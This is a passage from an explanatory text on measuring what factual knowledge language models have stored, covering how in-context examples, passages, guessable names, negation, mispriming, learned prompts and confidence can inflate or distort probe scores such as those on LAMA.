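Most of the large gains are on ambiguous templates. The religion template calls for an adjective such as "Islamic", but the labels are nouns such as "Islam". A single example is enough to show that a noun is expected. In such cases, scores with the original prompt underestimated what the model knew.

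The continent relation needs a different explanation because 72% of its labels are "Antarctica". A randomly chosen example and the tested fact will both have that answer about 52% of the time, so a model that just copied the example's answer would score at least 52% without using any geographic knowledge. The gain of 47.8 points therefore isn't evidence that BERT-large did more than copy, though it may have.

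Copying the answer from an example is more useful when the example's subject is similar to the one being tested. For "Rodmarton is a ___", BERT-large's top prediction was "farmer", with a probability of 3.9%. After an example about an airport, it assigned 16.9% to "town" and 14.7% to "village". After "Nantmor is a village", it assigned 75.5% to "village". The correct answer is "village", but that word is in the example. Adolphs and colleagues argue that the result with the airport proves BERT had learned what kind of thing Rodmarton is. However, the airport example also suggests that the answer is a kind of place, and the name Rodmarton sounds like an English village.

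Cao and colleagues' 2021 paper examined both templates and examples. To test templates, they built WIKI-UNI, the balanced version of LAMA. The correct answers in the two datasets had very different distributions, but the models' answers to a given template had much the same distribution on both, and accuracy was much lower on WIKI-UNI. The researchers concluded that some templates did well on LAMA in large part because they favoured answers that are common there. They also found that examples helped mainly by showing the model what type of answer to give, and did much less to help it choose the right answer of that type.

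### Format, type and false examples

Later experiments on causal models support this finding. In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) scored answers to 2,000 questions in two ways. The first required an exact match with the label or an alias, and the second accepted any output that contained the correct answer. The table gives both scores in percent.

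| Model | Exact match, no examples | Exact match, ten examples | Contains answer, no examples | Contains answer, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 14.65 | 35.05 | 35.20 | 36.75 |
| LLaMA-65B | 35.25 | 52.45 | 49.20 | 54.10 |
| GPT-4 | 58.60 | 65.90 | 64.65 | 69.15 |

Ten examples more than doubled LLaMA-7B's exact-match score but added only about a point and a half under the more lenient measure. The model was already producing most of these answers without the examples, but inside longer sentences. A larger share of the two stronger models' gain remains under the lenient measure, so the examples may have improved more than the format of their answers.

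Replacing the examples' answers with wrong ones of the same type tests whether examples help only by showing the format and type of answer expected. Yuan and colleagues did this by shuffling answers within each relation, so that one example gave the US Marine Corps as the military branch of a man who had served in the Royal Navy. Smaller models did about as well as with correct answers, but LLaMA-65B fell from 52.45% to 29.45%, well below its exact-match score with no examples.

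The model still had the facts stored. It scored 26.6% when the false examples contradicted facts it had previously answered correctly, but 42.9% when they were about facts it had got wrong. It seems to have detected that the answers in the prompt were false and continued the pattern. False examples are therefore a poor way to show a strong model only the type of answer wanted. Examples about invented subjects are safer because they can't contradict facts the model has stored.

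Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, tested this difference. They left out the template and listed pairs, such as Nobel laureates and their birth years, before the name they were asking about. Replacing 40 of 200 pairs with pairs about invented people had little effect on the probability that Mistral-7B gave to the correct years of the other laureates. Giving 40 real laureates the wrong years lowered that probability sharply.

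They also used a list of choices to control for the format and type of the answers. Across four models and 12 relations, models that wrote freely averaged 61% accuracy with 50 example pairs and 45% with ordinary templates without examples. When the models had to choose among 100 answers from the same relation, they averaged 78% with examples and 71% without. The gap shrank from 16 points to 7, which suggests that much of the original gain came from showing the models what an answer looks like.

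The remaining 7 points may come from a clearer presentation of the relation, as Wu and colleagues believe. But 50 examples also show which answers are common in a relation, and that helps a model guess. Repeating the comparison on relations with balanced answers would reduce this advantage.

### Invented and contradicted facts

Even when a passage contains the answer, a model might answer questions about real people and events from its stored knowledge, without finding the passage. Researchers can check how much the model needed that knowledge by using invented facts instead. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), a study of how well models find details in long texts, inserts made-up facts about fictional characters into Balzac's novels.

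In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) compared real and invented versions of the same text. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of each introduction with invented names, numbers and dates, but kept relationships such as totals and the order of events.

The table gives the accuracy of four of the nine models, in percent.

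| Model | Real version | Invented versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3 | 76.9 |

The models did nearly as well on facts that could not have been in their weights. So if a passage contains the answer, a correct response from a current model is almost no evidence that the model had stored the fact.

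Familiarity still helped a little. On questions where the passage stated the answer and the invented names changed it, all nine models scored 1.9 to 9.3 points lower on the invented versions, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them. Stored facts might explain this gap, but invented names probably also split into more tokens, which could make them harder to copy. The models rarely gave the real-world answer instead. It accounted for at most 3.2% of each model's mistakes on questions that required reasoning, and at most 1% on questions that only required finding the answer.

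When a passage contradicts a real fact, a model can answer from the passage or from what it learned in training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that state, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for Poland's capital. A model that answers "Warsaw" can't have copied the answer from the prompt, so the answer is good evidence that the model has stored the fact, although it could be a lucky guess. On average, the models gave the true answer for 30% of capitals, 58% of official languages and 7% of company founders.

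We learn much less from an answer of "London", because a model may give it whether or not it has stored the true answer. Some models had not stored the facts. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights named none of the tested books' authors correctly, even without a false statement in the prompt. Other models had stored the fact but followed the prompt. With the same false statement, changing how the prompt asked for the capital changed Qwen3-14B's rate of true answers by 95 percentage points.

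Even irrelevant text had large effects. When the researchers inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B's share of false answers rose from 29% to 93%. The same kind of filler made false answers much less common for some Qwen3 and Ministral models. A test that uses contradictions can show that a model has stored certain facts, but its score is not a stable measure of how many facts the model has stored.

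Models can answer correctly even when the passage lacks the answer, which is a problem for researchers who want to measure reading. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that models gave correct answers in 35% to 62% of cases where the passage didn't contain enough information. The study attributes most of these answers to stored knowledge, since the models also answered many of the questions correctly with no passage.

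### When a gain counts as better recall

Suppose a model gets a fact wrong without a passage and right with one. A researcher who wants to know whether the passage helped the model recall a stored fact could check the following:

1. **Does the passage contain the answer?** If the answer or an alias appears anywhere in it, copying is enough to explain the correction.

2. **Does the passage work for an invented subject?** If the answer isn't there, replace the subject with an invented name in both the prompt and the passage. A model that still gives the original answer can get it from the passage alone. The researcher should replace related names as well, because the models that Tighidet and colleagues tested became less accurate when a text mixed real and invented names.

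3. **Is the type of answer enough?** Remove the passage and state only what kind of answer the prompt needs. If the model now succeeds, the original prompt was probably unclear. This counts towards stored knowledge, but only weakly if there are few answers of that type.

4. **Does an unrelated passage work too?** A passage about another subject shows how often extra text corrects answers by accident.

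The passage probably worked as a reminder if it passes the first two checks and neither of the simpler changes produces the answer. Allen-Zhu and Li's artificial biographies meet the second condition by design, because the details before the employer's name were independent of it. In the Sandage example, the model would probably have answered "astronomy" for an invented name too. For Tedesco, naming the sport might have been enough to produce the answer.

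These checks also allow a rough estimate for a whole test. Suppose the passages don't contain the answers, and a model gives the correct answer for a share $a$ of the real subjects. With invented names in the same passages, it gives the original answer for a share $g$. If a passage is equally likely to give the answer away whether or not the model can recall the fact, the share of facts that it can recall with the passage is

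$$s = \frac{a-g}{1-g}$$

This is the correction for chance again, with $g$ in place of the accuracy of random guessing. If accuracy rises from 30% without passages to 50% with them, and $g$ is 20%, then $s$ is 37.5%. If none of the original 30% came from lucky guesses, only 7.5 of the 20 points gained reflect better recall.

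## Correct answers reached by guessing

A prompt can reveal its answer even without an added passage. Anyone who reads "Apple Watch" can guess that Apple makes it, and someone who has never heard of Astrid Lindgren may guess from her name that she came from Sweden. If a model could have guessed an answer this way, a correct completion is weak evidence that it has stored the fact.

### Names that contain or suggest the answer

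Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)*, later published as *E-BERT* (2020), imagine a friend at a quiz who correctly says that the actor Jean Marais's native language was French. The friend then answers "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, another French actor, and was evidently guessing from their names. BERT-base gave the same two answers. It also answered "Albanian" for Orane Demazis and "Kurdish" for Kad Merad, both also French actors.

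The researchers removed guessable facts from LAMA with two filters. The first drops a fact if the answer appears in the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". The second covers people's nationalities, languages and places of birth and death. For languages, the researchers prompted BERT for the language in which each part of the person's name is common, and dropped the fact if the correct answer was among the model's top three predictions. Over the 44 relations from T-REx and Google-RE, BERT-base's average score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after the second. BERT-large's fell from 30.6% to 24.6% and then to 23.0%.

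These drops don't prove that BERT guessed, because the removed facts might have been better known. Poerner and colleagues' model, E-BERT, offers a way to check because it can't use the spelling of the subject's name. It has the same weights as BERT, but in place of the name it receives a vector that another program learned from Wikipedia's text and links. The table gives P@1 in percent before and after both filters.

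| Relation | Facts before | Facts after | BERT-base before | BERT-base after | E-BERT before | E-BERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 982 | 191 | 85.6 | 31.4 | 41.6 | 42.9 |
| Named after | 645 | 160 | 61.6 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| Native language | 977 | 415 | 72.2 | 45.8 | 85.8 | 81.9 |
| Capital of | 234 | 218 | 73.9 | 74.8 | 41.5 | 42.2 |

On manufacturers, BERT-base's score fell by 54 points while E-BERT's rose slightly, so the removed facts were no easier than the rest for a model without access to the names. On native languages, BERT-base lost 26 points and E-BERT lost 4. Guessing from names therefore seems to explain most of BERT-base's drop on these relations.

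The figures also imply that BERT-base got about 99% of the 791 removed manufacturer facts right. It may have stored many of them, but this test can't show whether it did, because reading the name was enough to answer correctly.

The second filter makes the test harder than a fair sample would be, because it removes people whose names point to the right answer and keeps those whose names point to a wrong one. If a model has stored Ceccaldi's native language only weakly, his name may still lead it to answer "Italian". BERT-base's 45.8% on the remaining people is therefore a poor estimate of how many native languages it has stored overall. Some of that 45.8% may also come from lucky guesses, since French is the most common answer in this relation.

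### Negated prompts

A word that reverses a sentence's meaning may have little effect on a model that completes sentences by association. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested this by adding "not" or a similar word to LAMA's prompts. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". It gave "fly" a higher log-probability in the negated sentence (−0.3) than in the original (−0.5).

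On T-REx relations where many subjects share an object, BERT-large's first choice was the same with and without "not" for 45% of the prompts, and its two rankings of all the candidates had an average correlation of 0.85. On one-to-one relations, the figures were 23% and 0.47. After "The capital of X is not", the model tended to predict sensible continuations like "listed" and "known".

The share of matching answers isn't an error rate, because if a model wrongly gives Paris as someone's birthplace, the same answer correctly completes "was not born in ___". But the results suggest that BERT often predicts a word because it is associated with the subject, regardless of how the sentence relates the two.

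That association can still be specific to the subject. Kassner and Schütze checked this by comparing pairs of ordinary prompts with the same template but different subjects and answers. In most parts of LAMA, changing the subject altered the ranking significantly more than adding "not" did. A model may have learned to connect Platonism with Plato in particular and still be bad at negation.

They also trained a new BERT on artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but only 20% of new ones that followed from the same patterns. When they trained it further to label sentences true or false, it labeled all of them correctly. Learning to predict words had evidently not taught it how negation works, even with plenty of examples.

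### Misleading words before the prompt

In a second experiment, Kassner and Schütze took the prompts that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a wrong answer in front of each, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". They call this mispriming. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that the model then got wrong. The "close rival" is a wrong answer that the model had ranked highly for the original prompt, though well behind the correct one.

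| Facts | Random word | Answer to another fact | Close rival | Close rival, then 20 neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx, one-to-one | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| T-REx, many subjects share an object | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 26.6 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
| Google-RE, birthplaces | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |

BERT-large gave Moscow a probability of about 0.3 as the birthplace of Anatoly Alexine. Adding "Kiev?" before the prompt lowered that to about 0.002 and raised the probability of Kiev to almost 1.

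The researchers conclude that BERT's answers are closer to shallow pattern matching than to the recall of learned facts. Mispriming is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because repetition affects models even when the repeated word has nothing to do with the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that GPT-2 XL and four Llama models give a higher probability to any token already in the prompt. Even for a randomly chosen word, such as "Promotion", the probability could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. A model might therefore answer incorrectly despite having stored the fact, just because a competing word got this boost.

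Niu and colleagues largely undid the effect by switching off 3% to 10% of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The model's output then resembled its output without the extra text. So the misleading word had not destroyed whatever produced the original answer, though that answer could still have been a guess.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models and found that a sentence became more probable after appearing in the prompt, even if it was false. The effect was smaller in larger models but did not disappear.

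The mispriming results fit with guessing in one respect, because BERT-large lost the fewest answers on one-to-one relations, where each subject has its own answer and a common answer is rarely correct. However, these relations are about capitals, which are among the best-known facts in LAMA.

### Prompts that learn from their training data

To raise LAMA's lower bound, researchers began to search for better prompts automatically, using other facts of the same relation as training data. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* developed the most flexible version, OptiPrompt, which replaces the words of a template with vectors that need not match any real word. The researchers adjusted only these vectors, not BERT's weights, so that the model predicted the answers to 800 training facts per relation as well as possible. None of the training facts were in LAMA.

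With BERT-base, OptiPrompt got 48.6% of LAMA's T-REx facts right, 6.4 points more than AutoPrompt, the best earlier method, which searches for sequences of real tokens. This gain does not necessarily mean that BERT had stored another 6.4% of the facts, because some of the extra correct answers may have been guesses.

But a prompt can also learn from its training facts. Zhong and colleagues first showed that these facts contain patterns that help in guessing test answers. A program that always gave each relation's most common training answer got 17.3% on LAMA, and a simple classifier that linked words in the subject's name to answers got 24.6%. The classifier learned, for example, that an organisation with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA.

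They then trained OptiPrompt on a network with BERT's design but random weights. It got 19.9% of a slightly smaller set of facts right, compared with 50.8% for the real BERT-base. Nearly all the correct answers from the random network were the most common answer for their relation. For the continent relation, the prompt made the network answer "Antarctica" every time.

Even a small change to an ordinary sentence can make a model favour common answers. With LAMA's template "[X] has the position of ___", BERT-base answered "bishop" for 9.5% of the subjects. An automatically selected template that only added "a" before the blank raised this share to 50.9%. "Bishop" was the correct answer for 27.3% of the subjects.

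To see where the gains came from, the researchers called a fact "easy" if the simple classifier or a randomly initialised BERT trained on the same data could predict it. One version had all its weights randomised, and another had only its token vectors randomised. The table gives BERT-base's P@1 in percent. LPAQA is a collection of prompts earlier researchers found by mining text and paraphrasing.

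| Prompts | All facts | Both name filters applied | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA's handwritten templates | 31.1 | 21.8 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| LPAQA | 34.1 | 28.7 | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 31.3 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 38.4 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

OptiPrompt scored 34 points higher than the handwritten templates on easy facts and 9 points higher on hard ones. The gain on hard facts suggests that it also retrieves more of the knowledge stored in BERT. But a fact counts as hard only because three particular models failed to predict it from the training data, and OptiPrompt may have found patterns that they missed.

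### What is left of the lower bound

The random network has stored no facts, yet it scores 19.9% with a learned prompt, so scores from learned prompts are not a lower bound on how many facts a model has stored.

Subtracting 19.9 from the real BERT's score wouldn't fix this. BERT may have stored some of the facts that the random network got right by luck, so the subtraction could remove too much. It could also remove too little, because prompts may exploit the training data better when the network is already trained. AutoPrompt got nothing right with the random network, but for six relations it found prompts that made the real BERT give the most common answer more than 95% of the time.

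Handwritten templates aren't trained on facts, so this objection doesn't apply to LAMA's original scores, but guessing still affects them. With handwritten templates too, BERT-base did much better on easy facts than on hard ones, partly because common answers are easier to guess and perhaps partly because the model knows them better. Petroni and colleagues' scores are therefore a lower bound on stored facts only if correct guesses are excluded. Someone who writes several templates and keeps the one that scores best on the test is also fitting the prompt to the answers, though much less thoroughly than OptiPrompt does.

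### Looking for recall inside the model

If guessing and recall involve different processing, it might be possible to tell them apart by examining the network. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tried this with GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. Their method, PRISM, collects examples of four kinds of prediction:

- Generic language modelling: the model continues a Wikipedia sentence with something other than a name or number, so it isn't completing a fact.
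- Guesswork: the model gives an answer of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, but only for one wording of the prompt.
- Heuristics: the model gives the same answer for at least five wordings, but the subject is an invented person. The answer must come from a cue, such as the sound of the name or a city that often follows "was born in".
- Exact recall: the model gives the correct answer for at least five wordings, the filters find no such cue, and the subject's Wikipedia page is popular enough that the model has probably memorised the fact.

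"Gives" is slightly generous here, because the researchers counted any answer among the model's top three.

Saynova and colleagues needed a new dataset because earlier studies of how models recall facts had often treated every correct answer as recall. One widely used set has 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The researchers found that 510 of these answers probably relied on cues, and that 365 concerned facts so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them.

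The researchers used causal tracing to find out which parts of the network mattered. This method scrambles the model's representation of the subject, which makes the original answer less probable. It then restores one internal state at a time and measures how much of the lost probability returns. For exact recall in GPT-2 XL, the most important states were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Guesswork and generic text depended more on late layers at the end of the prompt. No single position stood out for heuristics.

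A mixture of answers, about a third each from recall, heuristics and guesswork, produced roughly the same pattern as recall alone. Earlier researchers could therefore have found a clear "recall" pattern in their averages even if many individual answers were guesses.

A small classifier given only the causal-tracing results identified the right category 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This is promising, but the classifier may partly have detected whether a name was familiar, because the heuristics examples are about invented people and the recall examples are about well-known subjects. A harder test would use real, equally well-known people, some with revealing names and some without. PRISM leaves out most real people with revealing names because the model could have either recalled the fact or used the name. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters miss some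 cues, especially in the names of things other than people.

### How much confidence reveals

Low confidence might also indicate a guess. LAMA doesn't let a model decline a question, so even its least confident answers count. Kissling and colleagues tested whether models' confidence on BEAR is calibrated, meaning that a model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%.

They turned the scores of the candidate sentences into probabilities and compared several measures of confidence. The simplest is the probability of the top answer. Another is its margin over the second-ranked answer. A third averages the top answer's probability over five wordings, counting zero for each wording where a different answer ranks first. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

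| Model | Top probability | Margin | Average over wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 45.2 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| ModernBERT-large | 40.0 | 25.4 | 11.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 15.4 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

Most models were overconfident, especially the masked ones. Lower accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference, because masked models were also worse calibrated than causal models with similar accuracy. The researchers attribute the masked models' poor calibration to the pseudo-log-likelihood, which ranks sentences well enough but isn't a real probability.

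Confidence helps filter out wrong answers. When Kissling and colleagues discarded the answers for which Gemma-7b's average confidence was below 0.1, they lost less than 30% of the answers, and accuracy rose by about 15 points from about 62%. They therefore discarded at most about 8 of every 62 correct answers.

A model's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones without separating stored facts from guesses. Suppose a model has learned that 60% of people with a certain kind of name come from one country. If it names that country with 60% confidence every time, it will be perfectly calibrated without having stored any individual's origin. Agreement between wordings doesn't rule out guessing either. PRISM's heuristics category for GPT-2 XL contains 8,352 predictions about invented people, and the model gave each of those answers across at least five wordings.

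Low confidence is more informative than high confidence. A model that changes its answer with every wording is probably guessing, or at least can't recall the fact reliably. High confidence rules out random guessing, but the model may still have made an educated guess.

### Knowing a rule and knowing a fact

A reliable inference is arguably also knowledge. People who work out from the name that Apple makes the Apple Watch do know who makes it, and few could say whether they ever learned it separately. Someone who wants a model to answer questions may not care where a correct answer comes from. Poerner and colleagues agree that reasoning from names is useful, but warn against confusing it with factual knowledge.

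A model that guesses birthplaces from names has learned a regularity, for example that people with Swedish-sounding names usually come from Sweden. This is different from having stored where Astrid Lindgren was born. Suppose a test covers 1,000 people with Swedish-sounding names, 900 of whom were born in Sweden. A model that has learned only the rule will score 90%, and all of its mistakes will be about the 100 exceptions. A model that has stored 900 individual birthplaces could get the same score, but the people it gets wrong need not be the exceptions.

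The difference matters for how probes are used. A model used as a database will be wrong about Daniel Ceccaldi and other exceptions if it answers from the rule. Researchers who try to delete Lindgren's birthplace from a model may succeed and still get "Sweden", because the rule is intact. A model that answers correctly in a second language may have applied the same rule without transferring any individual fact.

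Exceptions are the clearest test of whether a model has stored individual facts, but they are scarce and unusually hard. For ordinary cases, researchers can use invented names to estimate how many facts the model has recalled, as they can for passages. Suppose a model answers "Sweden" for 95% of real people who were born there and have Swedish-sounding names, and for 70% of invented people with similar names. By the same correction, the model has recalled (0.95 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 83%, of the real people's birthplaces, but the estimate can't show which ones.
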